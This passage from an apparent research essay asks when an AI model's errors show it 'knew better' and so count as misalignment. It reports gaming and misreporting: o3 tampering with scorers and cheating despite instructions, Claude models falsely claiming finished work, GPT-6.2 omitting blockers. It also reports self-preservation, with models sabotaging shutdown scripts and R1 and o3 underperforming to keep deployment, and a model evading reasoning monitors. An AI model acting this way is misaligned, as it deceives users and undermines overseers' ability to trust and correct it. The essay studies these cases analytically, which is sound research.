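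*Thinking to Recall*, the later study with the same lead author, supports this reading because thinking brought out answers that repeated sampling had missed. One of its two sets of questions covered the same four relationships as *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues found that weaker models generally gained more from thinking, and took this as a sign that those models had more hidden knowledge. But the two studies used different models, so we don't know whether thinking would have recovered the answers in the original 9%.

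Small changes to the prompt can also determine whether a model gives an answer it is able to produce. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one layout or instruction and incorrectly with another. Copying activations from partway through the successful attempt into the failed one corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, whereas activations from a different question almost never did. There were only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failed attempts per model, but in these cases the model could clearly produce the answer.

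Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) go further in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, arguing that most seemingly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model said yes every time. Yet a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance.

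The researchers then compared the strength of the model's "yes" and "no" for each conclusion. "Yes" was always stronger, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. This margin alone scored 0.89. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as a yes raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the margin.

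This result doesn't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. A constant bias towards "yes" raises the score of every answer to a question without changing their order, and Gekhman and colleagues compared only the order. The tasks also differ, since the small model judged a proposed conclusion and didn't have to come up with a name, as the models in *Inside-Out* did. A better prompt could bring out the small model's clear verdict, but no one has shown that a better prompt can bring out the spouses and record labels that the models in *Inside-Out* never produced.

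A direct test would be to try to elicit those missing answers by letting the model think first, rewording the questions, and supplying related facts that don't give the answer away. If most of the answers came out, "hidden" would mean little more than "not yet prompted". If many never did, that would strengthen the case that some information in a model can't reach its answers at all.

### Should readable information count as knowledge?

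The best reason to count an answer the model never gives as knowledge is that information can affect what a model does without appearing in what it says. Google DeepMind's broad definition of misalignment is based on the same reason. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model might use a candidate's race in its decision and give unrelated reasons for its recommendation.

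One argument against saying that the model knows the answer is that it may have no way to use the information. Gemma 2 had no access to the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" first. The researchers built that probe, trained it on thousands of labelled answers, and gave it a correct answer that the model had never produced. If the model has no way to turn the information into an answer, it could not have used that information to avoid the mistake.

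I think whether a model knows something should depend on whether it uses the information. In the hiring example, the information changes the recommendation, so it is fair to hold it against the model even if the model can't put it into words. *Inside-Out* did not test whether the information about the answers in the 9% changes anything the model does. Until someone shows that it does, or finds a prompt that brings the answers out, they are poor evidence that the model knew better.

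Even when a model does use information, this may reveal little about its aims. The small model that always said yes had information about which conclusions were valid, and this information affected its output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues found nearly the same behaviour in the version of the model that had not yet been trained on human preferences, so its constant "yes" looks more like a badly set threshold than an attempt to please people by agreeing.

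## What if a model gets the answer right only some of the time?

Codex solved one of its sample problems in 17% of attempts. After a failed attempt, it doesn't seem quite accurate to say either that the model knew how to solve the problem or that it didn't. It is natural to treat knowledge as a matter of degree instead and put a number on it, which can be done in several ways.

### Success rate, probability and stated confidence

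People use "how sure the model is" for at least three quantities. The *success rate* is the share of sampled answers that are right. The *answer probability* is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer, right or wrong. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, and it is calibrated if it matches the success rate over many questions.

Imagine a model that answers questions about capital cities and always adds that it is 90% sure.

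| Country | How the model divides its probability | Success rate | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Turkey | Istanbul 90%, Ankara 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Burkina Faso | Ouagadougou 30%, many other cities below 10% each | 30% | 30% | 90% |

When the model's favourite answer is right, as it is for Australia and Burkina Faso, its success rate equals its answer probability. For Turkey, the model strongly favours a wrong answer. Its stated confidence there matches its answer probability, but it is badly calibrated because it is right only a third of the time across the three questions.

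The success rate also depends on temperature, a setting outside the model. If the software always takes the most probable answer, the success rates become 100%, 0% and 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. If a model knows whatever it gets right more than half the time, this one would count as knowing the capital of Burkina Faso at one temperature but not at another. This practical problem is separate from the puzzles philosophers have raised about probability thresholds.

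### Errors on questions the model had always got right

If a model gives the right answer every time, it seems safe to say it knows the answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) tested how far such knowledge carries over to other prompts. Both used small open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

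*HACK* first gave each model three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once by always taking the most probable next token and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. It counted a model as knowing the answer if all six attempts matched the reference answer. The models got all six right on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of the Natural Questions. They got all six wrong on most of the others, and had mixed results on fewer than 6% of questions.

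Partial knowledge looks rare in these figures partly because the low temperature favours whichever answer is already most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the imaginary model would name Canberra about 69% of the time instead of 60%. Six right answers out of six are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a 90% chance of being right on each independent attempt would get all six right 53% of the time.

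The researchers then put the known questions into different prompts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used two. One is a child's request for help with a school project. The other, written with deliberate typos, describes a student called Bob, the weaker of two friends, who has to answer a hard test on which half marks are enough. *HACK* kept the Bob prompt and added prompts that demand accuracy, prompts in the voice of various characters, and 56 everyday prompts that human raters found fairly neutral, including one that tells the model not to speculate.

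All these prompts produced errors. The models in *HACK* got 4% to 6% of the known questions wrong in TriviaQA and 7% to 14% in Natural Questions. For instance, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for answers that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

Prompts telling the model to be accurate led to almost as many errors as prompts telling it to answer as Bob. On TriviaQA, Gemma got 4.22% of the known questions wrong as Bob and 3.97% wrong when told to be truthful. A wrong answer in Bob's voice might be a faithful response to the prompt, much as bad code can be a faithful continuation of bad code, but that does not explain the errors made under instructions to be accurate. The models seem to have reacted more to the change in context than to the new instructions. Some of the effect may have nothing to do with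 the instructions, since the altered prompts contained one worked example and the original test had three.

### How certain were the wrong answers?

Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the runner-up, and *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. A low value means the model keeps giving the same answer, even if the wording varies.

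The researchers then chose the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The range in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* was 10% to 40%. Multiplying these shares by the error rates for everyday prompts suggests that the models were certain and wrong on between 0.3% and 5% of the questions they knew.

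"Certain" is too strong a word for some of these answers. For one Mistral model, the cut-off was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about a fifth of its errors exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

A given model seems more prone to these errors on certain questions. Across pairs of everyday prompts, the sets of Natural Questions that a model confidently missed overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The error-prone questions mostly differ between models, even among questions that both models know.

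There is also some evidence that the six-out-of-six test separates two different kinds of error. The researchers used *steering*, which means adding a fixed adjustment to a model's activations to push it towards true answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had always failed. Most errors on known questions remained, so the result is stronger evidence that the two groups differ than that the model could easily have given the right answer.

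Simhi and colleagues call a confident error on a known question "certainty misalignment" and describe such errors as a form of dishonesty. They mean a mismatch between what the model knows and what it writes, which is not a finding about the model's aims. Llama could produce "polar bear", and the prompt explicitly asked for the truth, so its wrong answer, a fox, looks like misalignment under the Codex definition. But nobody has suggested what Llama might have been trying to achieve by giving that answer.

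### Why wording can matter when averages do not move

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, which seems to contradict these results. Part of the explanation is that the total can stay the same while the results on individual questions change. Suppose a model gets 700 questions right with one wording. With a second wording, it misses 50 of those but gets 50 others right. The total is still 700, but anyone who follows only the original 700 will find that the model now misses 7% of them. Simhi and colleagues started from questions the model had always got right, so a new prompt could only lower its score.

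The two groups also changed different parts of the prompt. Calderon and colleagues reworded the question and kept the surrounding instructions neutral, while Simhi and colleagues kept the question and changed the text around it. A model could easily answer consistently under one kind of change but not the other.

Newer models may be steadier when promised a reward or threatened with a punishment. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 20 short factual questions neutrally, with the promise of a reward and with the threat of a punishment. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including several from 2026, did extremely well. But with only 20 questions, the test could easily miss an effect as small as the one Simhi and colleagues measured.

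### The same mistake or a different one each time

If a model sometimes fails at a thing it can do, the pattern of its failures might reveal whether it has the wrong aim or is merely unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how far its individual answers are from that average. The paper's main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

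error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, which Hägele and colleagues liken to consistently pursuing a wrong goal. A score of 1 means all the error comes from inconsistency, and they call a model that fails this way a "hot mess".

A four-option question shows how the split works. Each answer is four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the distance between two answers is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The table gives the results for three imaginary models that each answer the question ten times.

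| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Right once, each wrong option three times | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| Right six times, the same wrong option four times | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |

This is one of the paper's versions. The main one uses logarithms of probabilities and gives 0%, about 73% and almost 100% for the same answers.

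Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, but the pattern held within single questions too. When the researchers split each question's attempts into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

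As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell roughly in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias did not change.

In their February 2026 summary, Hägele and colleagues suggest on this basis that future AI systems may fail mostly by accident, as factories do, and less often by steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained them for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not think this makes AI safe. Developers can still train a model towards a badly chosen goal, and they say the paper's tasks had no serious flaw of that kind.

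### Does scatter count against misalignment?

The argument has some merit. A capable system with a fixed goal should usually do the same thing in the same situation, because the same action will usually serve that goal. If a model picks the right option six times and three different wrong options on its other attempts, it is hard to name a goal that would explain the wrong choices.

But a model can have high error-incoherence even when its mistakes are all the same, as with the highest-scoring model in the table. It scores higher than the model that spreads its mistakes evenly because the measure also counts the difference between right and wrong answers as variance. *Incoherent*, in this sense, can mean little more than "right fairly often". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post published soon after the paper, criticizes it for switching between its technical definition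 of the word and the ordinary meaning. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the study's raw data and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend as models get larger.

Bias doesn't have to come from a wrong goal either. The imaginary model that names Istanbul as the capital of Turkey nine times out of ten does so because it has learned something false. Ignorance can also produce pure bias. In some of the tests, models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that couldn't tell which option was right and gave each one 25% every time would have no variance, so it would score the same as a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal.

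Inconsistent results can also come from a consistent goal. A good poker player, for example, bluffs unpredictably on purpose. For the programming tasks, the measure of variance was based on which automatic tests each piece of code passed. A model that wanted to sabotage the software could plant a different bug on every attempt, so that its code failed different tests each time. Its measured variance would be high even though its goal never changed.

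Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly coherent agent may give conflicting answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference, so some inconsistency reflects neither an aim nor a lapse. In one study they describe, models that were told to let themselves be shut down often sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish a set of problems. When researchers later made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance largely disappeared. The original instructions could be read in two ways, and the models may have read them differently on different attempts.

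To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model group the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They report the result as an effective number of positions, where 1 means the model always took the same position and 2 means it was evenly split between two. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06, while a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When they asked the fine-tuned model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

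This fine-tuning is a standard way to make a model misaligned on purpose, so inconsistency cannot rule misalignment out. Graham and colleagues lean toward a different conclusion, that such models are broken and have no stable aim that could be misaligned. The fine-tuned model also scored 16 points lower than the original on school mathematics, so some of its inconsistency may be due to lost ability. Other fine-tuned models in the study were inconsistent without any such loss.

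Changes in the success rate, and what causes them, are a more useful sign than scatter. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time under every prompt is probably just unreliable. If its rate drops to 20% whenever the user favours a wrong answer, the user's opinion is causing errors, even if we can't attribute any single wrong answer to it. The Codex experiment had the same form, with buggy examples in place of the user's opinion.

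### Guessing without saying so

Suppose the imaginary model names Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso and says that it is 90% sure. The right answer, Ouagadougou, was its most probable one, but with a probability of only 30%, so on most definitions the model did not know the capital. It might still have known better than to claim 90% confidence. Its probability was spread over many cities, and a second attempt would probably have produced a different name. If the model had access to that uncertainty, it could have said that it was guessing.

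Whether models have such access depends partly on their calibration, and the evidence is mixed. In both of Simhi and colleagues' studies, right answers tended to be more certain than wrong ones, so the models' probabilities did help distinguish them. But many right answers were uncertain too, and the Mistral figures suggest that training models to follow instructions made the probabilities less informative. These models were from 2024, but the middling scores that Yona and colleagues collected in 2026 also suggest that the signal is useful but far from reliable.

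The frontier models in *The Hot Mess of AI* could express doubt explicitly by dividing their probability among the four options. Hägele and colleagues report much the same results as when the models had to pick one. The models' stated probabilities must therefore have varied considerably between attempts at the same question. A model with a steady view of its own uncertainty would give roughly the same probabilities each time.

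One possible reason is that the model reasons at length in each attempt. It may reason its way to option B and report 90% confidence in it, then reason its way to option C on the next attempt and report 90% confidence in that. Neither report misrepresents the reasoning behind it, but both are badly overconfident, and the model would have to compare several attempts to notice.

There is better evidence that models can hold back guesses when they have a reason to. When Epoch AI retested models and told them that wrong guesses carried no penalty, the models almost stopped declining questions, so they had presumably been holding back guesses before. How often a model guesses therefore depends partly on policy, which developers and users can change without teaching the model new facts. This makes it more plausible that a model that guesses could have declined instead, but it does not show that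 the model would have declined the right questions.

Simhi and colleagues tested methods that withhold an answer when the model seems unsure. These did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors on known questions, as expected, since the model's probabilities showed no uncertainty. Probes that read the model's activations caught more of the confident errors, so there may be some trace of the error inside the model, though whether the model can use it is unknown. When Llama answers "Arctic fox" with high certainty, it has the right answer stored but no usable sign that anything is wrong, so Yona and colleagues would call that an honest mistake.

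So a failure can be harder to excuse when the model lacks the answer than when it has it. The guess about Burkina Faso could reasonably count as misalignment if the model's answers vary widely when someone repeats the question, it expresses doubt about similar questions under other instructions, and it could tell that the user wanted to know about the doubt. The last condition depends on the user. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine wants to know that the answer is a guess, while someone filling in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers just wants the guess.

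## If a model admits a fault when asked, did it know while acting?

Many models now work on long tasks with little supervision, where they can break rules as well as get facts wrong. When someone asks about a broken rule, the model often agrees at once that it did something the user didn't want. This doesn't necessarily mean that it knew so while acting.

The best-known evidence comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is set up or scored, without doing the task. METR gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 programming and AI research tasks, and o3 sometimes tampered with the scoring or searched for the answer the scorer would check against. It did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. On another set, where it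 could read the whole scoring program, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually did so in every run.

After o3 produced one of these plans, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions fit what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR expected o3 to see that the story was contrived.

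METR concluded that these models understand what users want and seem misaligned with it. METR's post contrasts them with an older AI that played a boat-racing game without general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. That system could not have known it was cheating, whereas o3 can describe the behaviour and explain what is wrong with it.

The conclusion is better supported for some tasks than others. Where o3 says its actions fitted the user's intention, it may have misread the task. METR suggests models might see some tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. The ten answers of "no" are much stronger evidence, but o3 gave them after making the plan.

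### Available and active knowledge

Knowledge is *available* if a model can produce it when something calls for it, and *active* if it is affecting what the model does at that moment. A driver doing 45 in a 30 zone may state the speed limit correctly as soon as a passenger asks. The answer shows that the driver knew the limit, but not that they were thinking about it while speeding. The passenger's question may have brought it to mind.

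Tests of factual recall measure whether a model can retrieve a fact when the question indicates which one is needed. During a long programming task, no one asks whether the current step is allowed, so the model may have to notice for itself that a rule applies, which is a different skill from answering a question about the rule.

Models also make harmless mistakes that they recognise when asked. GPT-4o did this with its failed ABAB rhyme, but hardly anyone would call a bad rhyme misalignment. So the fact that a model recognises its mistake afterwards can't be enough to show that it had a wrong aim.

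A model can also admit a fault without remembering what it knew while acting. When METR put its question to o3, the plan was still in the text that o3 was reading, so o3 could have judged it as it would judge anyone else's plan. A simple check is to show the same text to a different model. If the second model spots the fault just as easily, the first model's answer is little evidence of what it knew when it made the plan.

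The question may also be leading, since people rarely ask whether a plan is acceptable unless they have doubts. METR's results ease this concern somewhat, because o3 reliably answered yes on some tasks and so wasn't simply agreeing with an implied criticism. Asking the same question after honest solutions would also help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which researchers could look directly at what was happening in the model as it acted. They gave the model a maths problem and a tool that returned 492, although the right answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. At first this looked like possible deception, because researchers had found deception-related signals in the model's activations.

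The researchers then traced which internal signals had led to the false report. The model had calculated 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool. When it reported the result, this earlier calculation outweighed the tool's output. The signals for deception and mistakes appeared on the text that came after 491. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive anyone, but recognised that its report was misleading after writing it.

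If someone had asked the model at that point whether its report was accurate, it might well have said no. That answer would have been true, but it would not have been evidence that the model had intended to mislead. The case also shows that "active" is a matter of degree. The tool's real output was pushing the model towards 492 while it wrote its report, but too weakly to make it report 492.

### A rule the model may have forgotten

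METR left one task out of its count of reward hacking. The task allowed only a small set of programming operations, but in many runs models used forbidden ones. The scorer often failed to detect this, and the score was often very high. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break such rules for a better score or had "simply forgot[ten] about the instructions" because of limited ability.

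Asking the models about the rule afterwards would not have shown whether they had forgotten it while writing the code. The rule was in the prompt, so a model could find it there and admit the breach even if it had not considered the rule earlier.

Checking when the models break the rule would be more useful. A model that has forgotten the rule should use forbidden operations even where they leave the score unchanged or lower it. A model that breaks the rule only when doing so raises the score is probably responding to the score. Repeating the rule just before the model writes its code would also help distinguish the two cases, since a model that had forgotten the rule should then follow it much more often.

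In another task, o3 often assumed that the environment contained the answers to a set of programming problems, and it wrote code to read them. The environment contained no answers. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training that rewarded cheating could have produced the habit, but acknowledged that it wasn't clear whether this was really cheating. Like someone who tries to steal from an empty safe, o3 was wrong about the facts, yet its attempt is better evidence of what it was trying to do than the forbidden operations are.

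### Looking for evidence from before the act

The most direct evidence that a rule was active would be thinking in which the model states the rule and then decides to break it. METR and OpenAI looked for something close to this in o3's hidden thinking. OpenAI ran METR's automatic classifier on the thinking from 2,752 of METR's past queries, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. The flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking, much like the explanations o3 had given in its visible output.

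This shows that o3 was following a plan and had not stumbled into a high score. But a model can plan a shortcut without recognising that the user has ruled it out. A line such as "the user wants a real solution, but this will pass" would show both the plan and that recognition.

A model's use of the word "cheat" in its reasoning does not always settle whether it knew it was at fault. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes methods for finding the cause of a model's suspicious behaviour, because such behaviour may come from confusion and does not by itself establish misalignment. In one of its test cases, a model had to find a secret number from hints that were wrong 30% of the time, but it could also find and read the file that stored the number. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 76.8% of runs. Its thinking often included the phrase "But maybe we can cheat", and whether it considered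 cheating strongly predicted whether it did.

When the researchers asked Kimi at the end of a run about having read the file, it called the behaviour legitimate about 80% of the time. It never did so when they presented the same behaviour as a separate case to judge. The difference might come from Kimi tending to justify whatever came earlier in the conversation, or from it reading the task differently mid-task. Either way, it would be arbitrary to treat one of these verdicts as what Kimi knew while acting. The researchers note that a later judgment shows only what the model thinks on reflection.

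They eventually argued against the idea that Kimi believed it was defying the user, citing a lack of evidence for such a belief, but other possible explanations limited their confidence. They did conclude that Kimi takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer options that take less effort. That preference is a kind of motive, but a model could have it without realising that the user would object.

Breaking a rule right after a reminder is better evidence that a model knew it was breaking the rule than a later admission is, because the model didn't have to recall the rule unaided. METR designed its experiment well in this respect. It counted plans to cheat in o3's first output, when the model had had little time to lose track of the instructions.

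A reminder can still fail because the model misunderstands the situation. *Model Incrimination* studied this by giving DeepSeek-R1 a maths test after it found a document saying that models scoring above 50% would lose their knowledge of arithmetic and not be deployed. R1 sometimes got answers wrong on purpose. Its thinking often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do well or badly, so what looks like self-preservation may have been a misunderstanding.

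After the researchers added a sentence saying that the aim was to measure R1's full ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often because it gave the document more weight than the new sentence. More thorough changes, which made it clearer that the document was not an instruction to do badly, reduced this to 6.3%. Someone who had stopped after adding the first sentence could easily have concluded that R1 knew what the user wanted and was defying it.

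Similar changes also removed most of the underperformance in o3. Researchers who had studied o3 in a related test objected that confusion could not explain everything it did there. In their experiments, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment, but not when a high score had various other consequences. The first group replied that the prompt's references to deployment might have caused this pattern. They conceded that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly, but stood by their conclusion about R1.

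An instruction not to cheat is harder to misread than the document R1 found, but o3 might not have thought of its method as cheating. To rule that out, researchers would need to apply both of METR's tests to the same runs. If a model plans to cheat straight after the instruction, and reliably classifies the same method as cheating in someone else's work, then forgetting or misunderstanding the instruction is unlikely to explain its behavior.

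Concealment would be even stronger evidence, since a model usually has no reason to hide something unless someone might object to it. When o3 tampered with the scoring, it mostly didn't hide this and described its methods plainly in its output, which METR thought made the behaviour easier to catch. METR also warned that punishing models whenever a monitor catches them cheating could teach them to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. If a model trained that way didn't mention a rule in its reasoning, that would be only weak evidence that it had overlooked the rule. There is already some reason for caution with newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

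### Unfinished work that sounds finished

More recent complaints are less about tampering and more about misleading reports. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped parts of large or hard-to-check tasks, played down problems and announced that they had finished. When asked to reproduce the original reversal curse experiments, for example, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so.

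When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. The same thing happened when other software failed. In one case, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, the script's output showed that it had failed, and the model told Greenblatt that the job was done. When he later found that the machines didn't work and asked why, the model turned out to know about the failure.

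Greenblatt thinks these admissions suggest that the model might know "at some level" that it had not finished, but he isn't sure that this understanding was "saliently available" to it at the time. He also doubts that the model can explain its own behaviour. After stopping early and blaming time limits that didn't exist, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He thought this admission was probably little more informative than asking another AI to read the transcript and describe what seemed to be going on.

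He also ran into the problem of leading questions. He once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, and it took this as a hint and repeatedly asked him what the issue was. In other cases, asking revealed a real fault. One model had written a set of two-step questions that gave away the answer to the first step, and it presented a sample as if nothing was wrong. As soon as he asked whether it noticed any issues, it pointed out the flaw.

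On Redwood Research's blog, a reader of the post asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. The reader added that recognising one's own lack of ability is an ability that models largely lack. This is a good objection where quality is hard to judge, as in theoretical research. A model that can't tell good research from bad may sincerely report that its own is good. Another reader argued that such innocent mistakes could be the more serious danger, because the results would look right to both people and the model.

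The objection is weaker for the failed script. The model had the error message in its context, and it didn't need fine judgment to see that a failed script meant the task wasn't done. It was clearly able to assess the result, but we don't know whether it did so before writing its report.

Greenblatt's account suggests something more than inattention, because the omissions were mostly one-sided. The models tended to skip the harder parts, especially where it wasn't obvious whether they had done them, and their reports listed successes at length. If the models were simply forgetful, their reports should have left out some successes too.

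Second, the models sometimes made a false statement at the moment when the rule mattered. Greenblatt set up the software so that a model could stop only by writing a sentence to the effect that it had thoroughly finished the task and gone through a checklist. The instructions were to write this only if it was true, but the model sometimes wrote it when it was false. Unlike a question asked afterwards, this requirement came up just as the model was about to stop. The model may still have treated the sentence as a password and ignored its meaning, but it is much harder to argue that nothing had drawn its attention to the rule.

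Greenblatt calls the models misaligned but does not think they are carrying out a deliberate plan. He suspects that training on hard-to-grade tasks rewarded work for looking successful, and that this left the models with habits he compares to subconscious drives. If so, the one-sided omissions could come from a learned style of report-writing, without the models deciding at the time what to hide.

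His account is limited evidence because it rests mainly on his own use of two models, often on unusually difficult tasks with little human supervision. He says that for many of his examples, it isn't clear how much is due to misalignment and how much to lack of ability. He also gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

Models were still leaving out bad news in November 2026. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

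OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts this kind of problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't show that the model meant to mislead the user. The models mentioned obstacles more often when given extra instructions, which suggests a milder explanation, at least for the cases the instructions fixed. This is what we would expect if the models knew about the obstacles but didn't use that knowledge until prompted. They may also have misjudged how much detail the user wanted.

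Under the 2021 Codex definition, the same result counts *towards* calling the earlier omission misalignment, because it shows that the model could report the missing file. The more easily a reminder corrects a model, the stronger the evidence that it had the relevant ability, and the weaker the evidence that it was pursuing some other aim. o3's cheating is more worrying because it hardly responded to instructions, which is stronger evidence of another aim.

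### Working out one answer and giving another

In some cases, a model's knowledge is clearly active when the model goes wrong, because it writes down the right answer and then gives a different one.

Anthropic found cases of this while training Claude Opus 4.6 and called them *answer thrashing*, because the model goes back and forth between two answers. In one example, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. It noticed the error, wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, and at one point attributed this to a demon. Its final response correctly calculated 24, then gave the area as 48.

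The cause was an error in the training data. The answer key listed 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for giving the wrong answer. Anthropic traced the "48" in the model's output to an internal signal that was already present while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. A second tool, which describes a model's activations in words, indicated that the model recognised a classic problem whose standard answer was 48. The model had apparently memorised 48 and worked out a different answer, but kept giving the memorised one.

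Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong answer keys. It did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary trial use and did not expect it to be common outside training.

The evidence that the model knew better is excellent by the standards applied to o3. The model stated the right answer before giving the wrong one, recognised the mistake unprompted, and kept making it after reminding itself several times. It could surely tell that the user wanted the correct area. The Codex definition would therefore count the failure as misalignment.

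But for most of the transcript, the model seems to be trying and failing to write 24. This looks more like a slip of the tongue than a decision to mislead, and the model did nothing to hide the conflict in its thinking. The end of the transcript is less clear, because the model also proposed to accept 48 and move on, which seems more like giving up than a slip.

The model may instead have been aiming at the answer that training had rewarded. On that reading, 48 was no accident, and the complaints about typing errors poorly explained what was happening inside the model. Anthropic's tracing fits this reading too, since it shows where the 48 came from but can't settle whether to call that source a habit or an aim. Shah and colleagues' definition would apply either way, because they count failures caused by a faulty reward in training as misalignment, whatever the model knew.

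## What do theories of knowledge and ability require?

If a model works out that an area is 24 but writes 48, it has the right answer in some sense, but it is harder to say whether it *knew* the area. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases in people, and some now apply their theories to language models. The "knew better" test relies on knowledge to avoid the question of intent, so it matters whether we can use these theories to determine what a model knows without first determining what it was trying to do.

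### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. It counts a model as *believing* a statement if the model has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, such as "Boardwalk" compared with other clubs. The last column of the table applies each definition to model B from the Oasis example, which always names the club when given the band but never the band when given the club.

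| Definition | What it requires | Does model B know where Oasis first played? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The statement is true. The model believes it and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. | No, because it does not believe that the band that started at the Boardwalk was Oasis. |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is at least a partial justification for the belief. | Yes, if it can give good reasons or someone can trace the belief to a reliable text. |
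| Knowledge as a basic state | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank". | Unclear, since Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had found such a thing inside a model. |
| Intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it was aiming at the truth. | It depends on what led the model to the belief. |
| Predictive accuracy | The model believes the statement, and the belief leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. | Yes, unless the reverse question counts as relevant. |

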